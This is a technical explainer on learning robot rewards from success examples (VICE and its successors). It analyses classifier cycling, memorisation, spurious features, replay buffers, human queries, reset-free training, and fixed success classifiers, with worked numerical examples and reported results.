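The usual remedy, which AIRL also uses, is to keep negatives from past policies. After ten policies, one per slot, each slot makes up 8% of the negatives. The best classifier then outputs $0.1/(0.1+0.08)=0.556$ in every slot, with log-odds of 0.22, so no slot scores higher than the one the robot is using.

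Old negatives shrink the swings but never quite remove the incentive to move on. The scores even out only once the robot has practised all ten slots. After five, the best output is 0.385 in the slots it has used and still close to 1 in the others. If the robot settles in slot 1 after practising all ten, one more round there makes that slot's score 0.69 lower than the rest.

Randomising the starting position also helps. In Singh and colleagues' bookshelf task, the arm started from a different position each time, so a policy that picks the nearest slot already visits several slots. They also drew negative examples from all stored experience, but did not compare this with using only the latest policy's states. No one has measured how much cycling harms VICE in practice.

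### Successes among the negatives

As the robot improves, more of the classifier's negative examples, which come from the robot's own experience, show real successes, and the reward at the goal decreases. This is harmless in principle in imitation learning, where the aim is to become indistinguishable from the demonstrator. It is less acceptable to a user who wants the robot to put a mug on a coaster, because the robot gets the least reward for success once it has become good at the task.

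One remedy is to keep successes out of the negatives by ending episodes early. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median so far for ten steps in a row. On the line, an agent that walks straight to state 4 and has its episode cut off after two steps there spends a third of its time at the goal instead of 80%. The classifier's best output there rises from 0.556 to 0.75, and the log-odds from 0.22 to 1.10.

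Żołna and colleagues tested this on imitation learning, with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. The discriminator received single frames without actions, as VICE's does when it learns from photographs. GAIL did clearly better at lifting a block with early stopping than without it, but with early stopping alone it failed completely at inserting a block.

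In VICE, the rule relies on the classifier's own score, so it also ends an episode when the robot finds a posture that the classifier wrongly scores as a success. Fewer frames of that posture then enter the negative examples, so the posture keeps its high score for longer.

A more direct remedy is to move the agent's successes to the positives. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) does this for language models. Its method, R-AIRL, learns a reward from worked solutions and trains the model on that reward. R-AIRL counts the model's solution as a positive, alongside the expert solutions, if its final answer agrees with the expert's, rather than treating every solution by the model as a negative. The negatives are the model's solutions that disagree and expert solutions with deliberately inserted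 errors.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 3 billion parameters solved 31% of the test problems with the obvious set-up. Sorting its solutions by their answers raised this to 56%, before adding the corrupted expert solutions. The chance that the learned reward ranked a correct solution above a wrong one rose from 62% to 77%.

These numbers combine two effects, because sorting by answers also puts the model's writing style on both sides of the discriminator, which makes style a less useful clue. The remedy also requires a way to recognise success. An expert solution contains the right answer, so checking the model's answer against it requires no extra work, but a robot can't check its outcome against a photograph of a mug on a coaster in the same way. To use this remedy, VICE would need a person to label some of the robot's outcomes. Positive-unlabeled learning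 avoids the labels by treating the policy's states as an unknown mixture of successes and failures.

### A classifier that memorises its photographs

The formula $D=p/(p+\rho)$ describes a classifier with unlimited data. With only 80 photographs, a flexible network can fit the training data perfectly by outputting 1 for every photograph and 0 for every frame the robot has recorded, including its real successes, because no frame matches a photograph pixel for pixel. The agent then gets an equally bad reward wherever it goes.

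The hyperparameter table in the VICE paper lists nothing to prevent this, and Fu and colleagues relied on large sets of success examples instead. Methods that use fewer examples need regularisation, meaning any restriction that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

Mixup trains the classifier on blends of two inputs, with labels blended in the same proportion:

$$\tilde s=\lambda s_i+(1-\lambda)s_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

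Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are any two training images, $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels (1 for a success example, 0 for a negative), and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 70% success photograph and 30% robot frame gets the label 0.7. Training on these blends prevents the classifier's output from jumping from 0 to 1 at a sharp boundary, so the agent can follow gradual increases in the output.

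Mixup overlays two images, so a blend can show two faint mugs rather than one mug halfway to the coaster. A score that changes smoothly between images may therefore not change smoothly along the robot's path. Singh and colleagues still found that mixup greatly helped in two of their three simulated tasks, opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly hurt in the third, pushing a mug. It may have hurt there because a smoother score also blurs small differences, such as a mug that is 2 centimetres off its coaster. This test used success examples, unlike the evidence for most other regularisers.

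Label smoothing leaves the images alone and softens the labels, for instance to 0.9 and 0.1. The best output becomes

$$D=\frac{0.9\,p+0.1\,\rho}{p+\rho},$$

which always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so the log-odds stay between −2.2 and 2.2. On the line, the ideal reward in states 0 to 3 rises from minus infinity to −2.2, while at the goal it hardly changes (0.18 instead of 0.22 for the best policy). Label smoothing limits how extreme the reward can get, but it doesn't stop a network from memorising. A classifier that outputs 0.9 for the 80 photographs and 0.1 for everything else still tells the agent nothing.

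The gradient penalty from the circling model does address memorisation. If the score can't change steeply, a robot frame that looks almost the same as a photograph must get almost the same score. Spectral normalisation also limits how steeply the score can change, but it does so by restricting the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by that value. Without it, a network whose three layers can stretch distances by factors of 3, 2 and 4 could make a tiny difference between images up to 24 times as large. After normalisation the factor is at most 1, as long as the functions between the layers don't stretch distances either. Spectral normalisation limits the slope everywhere, while the gradient penalty acts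 only at the inputs where the training program measures the slope.

Other remedies come from ordinary supervised learning. Weight decay keeps the network's weights small, and dropout switches off random units during training. Data augmentation trains the classifier on randomly altered copies of each image, which makes individual images harder for it to recognise. Żołna and colleagues found data augmentation necessary for every discriminator they trained.

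### Features that have nothing to do with the task

A classifier can also separate the two sets by a real but irrelevant difference. For example, the user may have taken most of the photographs with a lamp on, while the robot practises day and night. Such a feature is called spurious because it correlates with the label but is unrelated to success.

Żołna and colleagues argue that such features cause more trouble as the agent improves. At first, the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's frames from the examples using features relevant to the task. Later, the agent's frames match the examples in those features, and the discriminator has to rely on whatever differences remain.

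The line of ten states can put numbers on this argument. Let the lamp be on in 90% of the success examples and in 50% of the policy's states, whatever the agent is doing. The table shows how far each clue by itself can reduce the classifier's loss below the loss from guessing. (The reduction is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets.)

| Clue | Policy with 1% of its time at the goal | Policy with 80% of its time at the goal |
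|---|---|---|
| The agent's position | 1.33 | 0.15 |
| The lamp | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Position is by far the better clue early in training, but the lamp is better by the end. A classifier that uses both would give the best policy a reward of 0.81 at the goal with the lamp on and −1.39 with it off, and the agent cannot change this difference. If the agent could reach the switch, it would learn to turn the lamp on.

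Żołna and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in control than in image generation, because an image generator controls every pixel the discriminator receives, while a robot can't change the lighting or the objects' starting positions. They also doubt that the regularisers above can solve it. A spurious feature may well be easier to learn than the relevant one, in which case restricting the network more strongly only makes it rely more on the spurious feature.

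TRAIL gives the discriminator examples of what to ignore. It collects two "constraining sets", one from the expert's recordings and one from the agent's, which differ only in irrelevant ways. The first frames of each episode work well because neither the expert nor the agent has done anything yet. Whenever the discriminator tells the two sets apart with at least 50% accuracy, training reverses the discriminator's objective on them, so that it unlearns the irrelevant features it was using without anyone having to list them in advance.

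TRAIL matched the expert on all four of the main simulated tasks, which involved lifting, stacking and inserting objects. Plain GAIL learned at most to lift. An agent given the same demonstrations and a true sparse reward also learned only to lift, which suggests that guidance from a discriminator helps considerably once the discriminator relies on features relevant to the task. Żołna and colleagues then changed the colour of the gripper in the expert's recordings. GAIL got worse at lifting, even with data augmentation and early stopping, while TRAIL did better than the expert. Plain GAIL also failed when two irrelevant blocks were on the table.

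All of this evidence comes from imitation, and the remedy can't be applied to VICE unchanged, because a photograph of a finished task has no first frame. The user could also photograph the scene before doing the task, with the same camera and lighting, but this would still miss differences that appear only at the end, such as the user's hand in the corner of the finished picture.

*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) addresses the same problem by dividing features into causal ones and spurious ones, which by definition don't generalise beyond the training set. It regularises the discriminator to favour features whose relation to the label stays the same. According to the paper, a policy trained on spurious features can settle in a part of the state space that corresponds to no meaningful behaviour.

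### Half a million imitation agents

It is hard to know which of the many remedies matter, because papers usually test one change against one baseline. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested them together in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. They wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, including four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways to regularise the discriminator, and used it to train over 500,000 agents.

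The tasks were ten combinations of a simulated environment and a type of demonstrator. Five were walking and running tasks, and in the rest a five-fingered hand had to align a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. Each agent got 11 demonstrations, keeping only every 20th step. The first round trained more than 120,000 agents with all settings chosen at random. The second trained more than 250,000 in the same way, but without the options that had clearly failed. For each option, Orsini and colleagues report the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what someone could expect after tuning everything else with 13 random attempts. Tuning the other settings matters because the choices interact. For instance, the best learning rate for the discriminator depends strongly on the regulariser.

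Regularisation mattered only in the harder environments, from the simulated humanoid upwards. Many earlier papers had tested their regularisers only on easy tasks, where agents could do very well without any. Spectral normalisation performed best overall, but dropout and weight decay often matched it and the gradient penalty.

Several other findings bear on VICE's design:

- Leaving the actions out of the demonstrations cost very little.
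- Building the policy's action probability into the discriminator, as VICE's formula does, significantly hurt performance.
- The log-odds reward was the best choice for demonstrations by a trained agent, but $-\log(1-D)$ was better for demonstrations by people.
- Clipping the reward helped little, except with FAIRL's reward, which did much worse than the others in the first round.

The second finding counts against a part of VICE that follows directly from its derivation. The third is that demonstrations by trained agents are a poor substitute for human ones. Orsini and colleagues used human demonstrations in only two of their ten tasks, so this finding is a reason for caution about their own study as well as the field. Photographs taken by a user differ even more from both kinds of demonstration. The agents in the study also received joint angles and positions instead of images, so memorising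 images could not be a problem.

A classifier that learns too fast separates the success examples from the agent's states completely, which leaves the agent without guidance. One that learns too slowly lets the agent keep exploiting the classifier's old mistakes. Orsini and colleagues also found that the best learning rate for the classifier can be 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's.

Singh and colleagues, working with success examples, trained the classifier at a similar pace by limiting its number of updates. They used the same learning rate for the classifier and the policy. They tried 5, 10 and 100 classifier updates per 1,000 time steps, and 10 worked well in almost every case. If the agent updates its policy once per time step, as is usual for their algorithm, this is one classifier update for every 100 policy updates.

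### Values learned from old rewards

Many reinforcement learning algorithms also train a network to estimate the value function. In VICE, this network's target changes whenever the classifier is updated. The problem is worst in off-policy training, because stored experience can be thousands of steps old.

For example, the classifier might at first give a reward of 0.6 per step to a mug leaning against the edge of its coaster. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever is worth 60. After retraining, the reward at the edge drops to 0, and a mug on the coaster earns 0.5 per step, which is worth 50. If the program stored each reward along with the experience, and 90% of the visits to the edge date from before the change, the estimated value of staying at the edge settles near 54. This is still more than 50, so the agent keeps leaving the mug at the edge.

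To remedy this, Singh and colleagues store only the state, action and next state of each step, and relabel the step with a reward from the current classifier each time they use it for an update. This takes some extra computation but no extra experience. They did not test how much relabeling helps.

Relabelling corrects the rewards at once, but the value function adjusts more slowly. When the reward at the edge becomes 0, each full round of updates reduces the value of staying there by only 1%, so the value takes 19 rounds to fall from 60 to below 50. This is another reason to update the classifier slowly. Fu and colleagues' original algorithm avoids outdated rewards by collecting new experience in every round, but this requires many samples.

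A related problem appears at the start of training. Orsini and colleagues pretrained the policy with behavioural cloning, but it usually got worse right away because the value function and discriminator used to train it were still random. In most environments, the overall gain from pretraining was very small.

### Stabilisers for language-model reasoning

Work on language models has faced the same instabilities. Fanconi and colleagues use three stabilisers in R-AIRL. They keep positives and negatives from the 50 most recent batches so that the discriminator doesn't train only on the latest solutions. They also update the discriminator three times for every policy update and clip the reward to a fixed range.

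The right ratio of discriminator updates to policy updates evidently depends on how much each update changes each network, so a ratio from one system is a poor guide to another. R-AIRL makes three discriminator updates per policy update, apparently the opposite of the advice from robotics, but each of its policy updates uses a large batch of complete solutions. The policy can therefore change a lot in one update, and a discriminator that lagged behind would give it a noisy reward.

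Of the three stabilisers, Fanconi and colleagues tested only clipping separately. A 3-billion-parameter model solved between 52% and 58% of the GSM8K problems with every clipping range they tried, and 58% without clipping. This agrees with the finding from the large imitation study. The problem of an outdated value function does not arise in R-AIRL, because its policy update compares several solutions to the same problem and does not need to predict future reward.

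How often the discriminator gave a score mattered more. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 85.8% of the GSM8K problems when it got one score at the end of each solution, but only 38.4% when it got a separate score for every token (a word or a piece of one). It solved 70.1% when it was trained only to imitate the expert solutions. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the drop to the discriminator's mistakes, which add more noise to the reward when every token gets its own score. The drop was much smaller for some other models, and in two of the nine combinations of model and data set, a score only at the end was not the best option. The result is still a concern for VICE, which relies on a score at every step to guide the agent to the goal.

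Fanconi and colleagues also warn against judging an adversarial run by its training curves. In some runs the learned reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, with no lasting gain in correct answers. They could tell because they had test problems with known answers. For a robot that learns from photographs, someone has to watch and count how often the robot succeeds.

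## Off-policy versions and tests on robots

Fu and colleagues tested VICE only in simulation, where experience is easy to collect. Their algorithm is on-policy, so it discards each batch of experience after one round of updates. Multiplying the batch size by the number of rounds gives about 750,000 time steps for the maze and 10 million each for the ant and the cylinder-pushing arm. In later experiments at Berkeley, a physical arm took roughly 6,000 steps an hour. At that pace, the maze run would take about five days of continuous operation, and each of the other two would take more than two months.

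The other obstacle was the number of success examples, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 per task. Singh and colleagues put it at about 50,000 for images, but the table in the 2018 paper doesn't support that figure. Even so, collecting 1,000 photographs for one task is a lot of work.

### Reusing old experience

Singh and colleagues dealt with the first obstacle by switching to soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that also maximises reward plus entropy. It stores every step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so a single step on the robot can contribute to many updates.

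Their program uses the score $f(s)$ as the reward instead of the log-odds, because the log-odds already include the entropy bonus that soft actor-critic adds.

The classifier's negatives also come from the replay buffer, which departs further from the theory. Let $\rho_B(s)$ be the share of state $s$ in the buffer. In theory, each stored state needs an importance weight, $\rho(s)/\rho_B(s)$, but Singh and colleagues leave the weights out. They cite Finn and colleagues for the theory and Kostrikov and colleagues for evidence that omitting the weights works in practice. Without the weights, the formula for the classifier's optimal output has $\rho_B$ in place of $\rho$.

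Suppose that on the line of ten states, the agent's share of time at the goal rises steadily from 0 to 80% during training. At the end, the goal makes up only 40% of the buffer. The classifier's best output in state 4 is 0.71, and $\log(p/\rho_B)$ is 0.92, instead of the 0.56 and 0.22 that the current policy's data alone would give. Old failures therefore keep the reward for success higher until successes fill the buffer too.

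Sampling from a replay buffer makes the classifier slower to correct new mistakes. If the robot finds a posture that the classifier wrongly scores as a success and spends 250 steps in it, those frames are only 5% of a buffer of 5,000, so the classifier seldom trains on them. The stored actions also come from older policies, but the derivation assumes they come from the current policy $\pi$ in the discriminator's formula.

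With these changes, and with the current policy used to sample actions for the photographs, VICE could run on a physical arm for a few hours. It still had to learn from far fewer photographs.

### Asking about the state that looks most successful

Singh and colleagues addressed this by having a person label some of the robot's states. At fixed intervals, the program picks one state from the robot's recent experience and shows the image to a person, who says whether the task is done. They call this reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ). On its own, RAQ starts with a classifier trained on labelled examples and adds each answer, yes or no, to the training set. VICE-RAQ combines these queries with VICE's negative examples.

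The program always asks about the state with the highest score since the last query:

$$k=\arg\max_t f(s_t).$$

Singh and colleagues found that the standard active learning rule, which requests a label for the state the classifier is most uncertain about (the one with an output nearest 0.5), did not work very well. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.5 for a frame in which the arm hides the mug and 0.97 for a frame with the arm in an odd posture. The standard rule would select the frame with the hidden mug. But the policy gets a higher reward in the odd posture and is learning to go there, so a wrong label there does far more damage. The classifier needs to avoid false positives, which occur only in states with high scores, more than it needs to be accurate everywhere. Failure examples are also easy to collect, so a query that will probably produce one more wastes the person's time.

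This argument fits RAQ better than VICE-RAQ. VICE-RAQ does nothing with a "no" answer because the state is already among the negatives. A query helps only if the answer is yes, which adds the image to the success examples. The highest-scoring state is still a good choice for VICE-RAQ, but the reason is that it is the most likely to be a success.

A confirmed success also stays in the replay buffer, so it serves as both a positive and a negative example. This does little harm, because with 81 success examples, 5,000 stored states and equal weight for the two classes, a classifier that could recognise the image would output $5000/5081\approx0.98$ for it. The new examples may also have an advantage over extra photographs taken beforehand. They come from the robot's own practice, with the same lighting and the same arm in view, so the classifier is less able to rely on irrelevant differences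 between the success examples and the stored states.

Under this rule, the program will probably never request a label for a kind of success that the photographs leave out and the classifier scores low.

### Ten examples in simulation

The simulated tests used a seven-joint arm, images of 48 by 48 pixels and only 10 success examples per task. The three tasks were to push a mug to within 3 centimetres of its goal on a coaster, to hook a cabinet door and open it by 45 degrees, and to pick up a tennis ball and hold it 20 centimetres above the table. Singh and colleagues tuned each method on each task, then ran it again with five random seeds.

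VICE solved the pushing task with every seed, with or without queries. RAQ, a fixed classifier and a sparse success reward each solved it with only some seeds. On the door, VICE-RAQ reached a success rate of nearly 100%, while VICE and RAQ each failed in some runs. The fixed classifier and the sparse reward failed on the door with all seeds but one. VICE-RAQ was also clearly the best at picking up the ball, and VICE did slightly better than RAQ.

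The pushing result is surprising if VICE needs thousands of examples, because here it succeeded with 10 and without queries. Singh and colleagues did not vary the number of examples, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement over the 2018 results comes from the new algorithm and how much from the tasks. The door and ball tasks do show that queries can make runs succeed that would otherwise fail.

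### Three tasks on a physical arm

Singh and colleagues supplied 80 success examples per task for the physical arm. The camera image was the only input, without joint angles or gripper position. They tested each trained policy in 10 trials.

| Task | Training | Queries in VICE-RAQ | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 6,200 steps, about 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
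| Drape a cloth over a box | 25,000 steps, about 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 19,000 steps, about 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

VICE beat the fixed classifier on two tasks without querying the person during training. On the bookshelf task, VICE-RAQ succeeded where RAQ failed completely, so the queries were not enough without the automatic negatives. The draping task doesn't show whether combining the two helps, since either one was sufficient.

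Ten trials is a small sample. A policy that succeeds 75% of the time would pass all ten in about one of every 18 such tests. More importantly, the table gives one success rate per method and task and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. In simulation, VICE's results varied a lot between seeds on the harder tasks, so a score of 0% or 60% on the robot could partly reflect an unlucky run.

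VICE's 0% on pushing is surprising because it succeeded every time on the simulated version, with an eighth as many examples. The shorter training time may explain the difference. In the simulated run with queries, the first query came only after 25,000 steps, four times the length of the whole run on the physical arm. So VICE without queries might have learned to push the mug eventually, and the queries may only have sped up the learning. Singh also describes another pushing task, the one with the green object and the red marker, which VICE learned successfully and where its success probabilities closely tracked real success.

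The comparison is also uneven because VICE-RAQ received up to 25, 50 or 75 more labels than VICE. Testing whether choosing the images cleverly matters would require giving VICE the same number of extra photographs at the start, which Singh and colleagues did not do.

Labelling takes little effort. The queries covered between 0.2% and 0.4% of the robot's steps, whereas by Singh and colleagues' count, an earlier method in which people compared whole trajectories needed about a thousand answers even in simulation. But a query comes every two to five minutes, so somebody has to stay nearby. Singh and colleagues list this among the method's limitations and suggest better measures of the classifier's uncertainty, or a classifier shared between tasks, to reduce the number of queries.

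### Training without resets

Somebody had to stay near the robot anyway to put things back after each attempt. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) tried to remove this job too in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. Their robot is a three-fingered hand that learns from camera images. It gets its reward from a VICE classifier and trains with soft actor-critic, as in Singh and colleagues' version. A person supplies images of the finished task but doesn't stay while the robot trains.

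Combining these parts in the obvious way did not work. Zhu and colleagues examined why in a simulated task where the hand moves a loose object to a given position and orientation. The table gives the approximate number of training samples needed to bring the average error below a set threshold, over three seeds. The hand-written reward uses the object's true position.

| Input and reward | With resets | Without resets |
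|---|---|---|
| Object coordinates, hand-written reward | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Object coordinates, VICE | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Images, hand-written reward | 800,000 | Not reached |
| Images, VICE | Not reached | Not reached |

With coordinates, VICE needed 2 to 3.5 times as many samples as the hand-written reward. A good engineered reward was clearly better here, whereas in the 2018 result VICE roughly equalled an engineered reward and beat a sparse one. A person who can write a good reward should probably do so.

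Even the runs that reached the threshold without resets produced policies with very high errors when Zhu and colleagues tested them from new starting positions. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the training experience, because once the object is at the goal, the hand stays there and gathers almost no experience of anything else.

On the line of ten states, an agent that is reset every 20 steps spends 20% of its time on the way to the goal. If it instead walks to the goal at state 4 once and stays there for the rest of 10,000 steps, that share drops to 0.04%. The agent then gets hardly any practice at reaching the goal, and nearly all of the classifier's negatives are successes. Resets thus also specify which states the agent has to be able to succeed from.

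Earlier methods trained a second policy to return the robot to a fixed starting state. Zhu and colleagues instead trained the second policy to disturb the scene, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states. The two policies take turns, each running for a fixed number of steps. They also trained a network to compress and reconstruct the camera images, and gave the compressed images to the policy as input. They call the whole system R3L.

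The simulation tests compared R3L with plain VICE, versions that lacked one of the two additions, and a learned reset policy, using ten seeds. R3L did best across the three tasks and was the only method to solve them all. Most versions solved the easier tasks, but moving the loose object required both additions. The learned reset policy's results varied widely with the choice of reset states.

On the physical hand, Zhu and colleagues tested the disturbing policy without the image compression. The hand learned to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a target in 17 hours, and to move beads on an abacus row to within 2 centimetres in 5 hours. It succeeded from nearly all starting positions, whereas with plain VICE it failed from most. So VICE's classifier can supply the reward for unattended training, as long as something else keeps the robot's experience varied.

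### Photographs from the ends of demonstrations

In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) argue that R3L's approach of disturbing the scene at random works less well in a larger workspace, where there are many unfamiliar states and most are useless. Their method, MEDAL++, uses a small set of demonstrations instead. It has a forward policy that does the task and a backward policy that undoes it, each with its own classifier.

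The forward policy uses a simplified version of VICE's classifier, an ordinary image network that leaves the policy's action probability out of its formula. Its positive examples are the last few frames of each demonstration, so nobody has to photograph finished tasks separately, and its negatives are the states the forward policy visits. The backward classifier uses the earlier frames of the demonstrations as positives. The backward policy therefore learns to return to places along the demonstrated route, and the forward policy practises from all of them.

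Sharma and colleagues introduce VICE with the log-odds reward but train both MEDAL++ policies with $-\log(1-D)$, the form GAIL uses, and don't explain the change. This reward favours long episodes, but that bias matters less here because each policy runs for a fixed number of steps before the other takes over. The reward also gives weak guidance far from the goal, which the demonstrations partly make up for. MEDAL++ samples demonstrated steps more often than their share of the data and also trains the policy network to predict the demonstrator's actions.

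They chose VICE over a frozen classifier because nobody has to collect failures and the reward is harder to exploit. They also preferred it to GAIL because it leaves the robot free to choose its own actions. The neural network controlling the robot takes time to compute each action, so exactly copying the actions of a person steering the robot can be a poor strategy or even impossible.

They use spectral normalisation, mixup and random crops of the images to keep the classifier from becoming too accurate to guide the robot.

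On four tasks with a physical arm, including hanging a cloth on a hook and inserting a peg, practice raised success rates by 30–70% compared with a policy that only imitated the demonstrations. In a simulated benchmark for training without resets, MEDAL++ learned more efficiently than R3L. These results support the complete system, but they can't isolate the VICE classifier's contribution because MEDAL++ also changed the resets, the use of demonstrations and the reinforcement learning algorithm.

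Much of the gain in speed since 2019 has come from engineering. *SERL* (2024), a software library for training physical robots, combines an efficient off-policy algorithm with a robot controller and ready-made methods for learning rewards and automating resets. With *SERL*, policies for inserting a circuit board, routing a cable and moving objects took 25 to 50 minutes each to train on average. Singh and colleagues' robot arm took one and a half to four hours, though on different tasks.

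### Fixed classifiers with labelled near misses

Even with faster training, it remained unclear whether the classifier should keep changing. HIL-SERL, a 2025 system in which a person corrects the robot as it learns, trains its success classifier before that learning begins. *PAKT*, from September 2026, obtains its reward the same way and describes the method in detail.

For each task, an operator steers the robot through short attempts and holds down a button whenever the task is complete. Frames recorded with the button down become positive examples (about 1,500), and the rest become negatives (about 3,000). The classifier adds a small trainable part to a pretrained image network and needs only 100 optimisation steps. It is then frozen, and the robot receives a reward only when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85.

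The operator deliberately includes failures that look like successes, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted, sits crookedly or touches the wrong slot. *PAKT* reports that these near misses reduce false positives and make the reward considerably more reliable. VICE automates this step by using the mistakes the robot makes during training, so a person doesn't have to guess in advance which ones might be rewarded.

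With fixed classifiers as rewards, *PAKT*'s final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of 100 test runs on each of four assembly tasks, and the HIL-SERL baseline's in 85% to 100%. The memory-module figures are averages over five training runs and the others come from single runs, all with one operator. Both systems built their rewards the same way, so the difference between them is not evidence about the reward, but a fixed classifier evidently did not prevent success rates near 100%.

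That seems to contradict the 0% that Singh and colleagues measured three times, but the conditions differ in ways that all favour *PAKT*. The robot starts with the part already in its grip, and its starting position varies by only 2 centimetres in each direction, so it visits a small region where a person can cover most of the possible mistakes. It also has 20 demonstrations to learn from, and the operator takes over whenever it strays. Under such close supervision, the policy has little chance to discover a strange posture that the classifier misclassifies as success.

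The threshold also changes the classifier's role. In VICE, gradual changes in the score lead the agent to the goal. *PAKT* discards those changes and uses the classifier only to detect whether the task is done. The person guides the agent instead, through demonstrations and corrections. The reward is much easier to learn because it doesn't have to guide the search.

Labeling is also quick. If the program records frames at the policy's rate of 10 per second, 4,500 frames take seven and a half minutes. VICE was originally appealing because nobody has to collect failures, but that saves little time when an operator can label thousands of frames by holding down a button. It is more useful in a household or another open setting, where no operator can think of every failure. *PAKT* doesn't include a version with a continually updated classifier, so it is unknown whether one would do better on its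 tasks.

### What robot researchers use in 2025 and 2026

Among the recent robot systems discussed earlier, *WoVR+* also freezes its classifiers, while *Robometer* and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* rely on large pretrained models. Unlike VICE, none of them trains a classifier to distinguish success examples from the robot's latest states. These papers suggest that VICE's approach is less common now, but they are too few to establish how common it is.

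The survey of related work by Tsao and colleagues, from June 2026, gives a similar picture. They cite ten recent papers on robot learning with only a sparse outcome reward and fourteen on rewards from pretrained vision-language models. They discuss three papers, including VICE, that train a classifier to recognise successful states. Authors choose such citations to suit their own argument, so these numbers are only a rough indication.

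The papers explain why they chose their own methods more fully than why they rejected VICE. *PAKT* says it uses a separate classifier for each task because success looks different from task to task, and that it uses near misses to prevent false positives. It gives no reason for freezing the classifier. One likely reason is that a frozen classifier applies the same standard throughout, so stored rewards stay valid and a rising success rate means the robot is improving.

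Tsao and colleagues object that a classifier like VICE's learns whether a state is a success, while a robot still working towards the goal needs an estimate of whether a state and action are likely to lead to success. The criticism is fair, since VICE's guidance before the robot reaches the goal depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Their method is otherwise close to VICE, but it drops the fixed set of success examples. They describe it as a form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. VICE-RAQ also moved away from a fixed set in 2019, by adding single images that a person had confirmed as successes.
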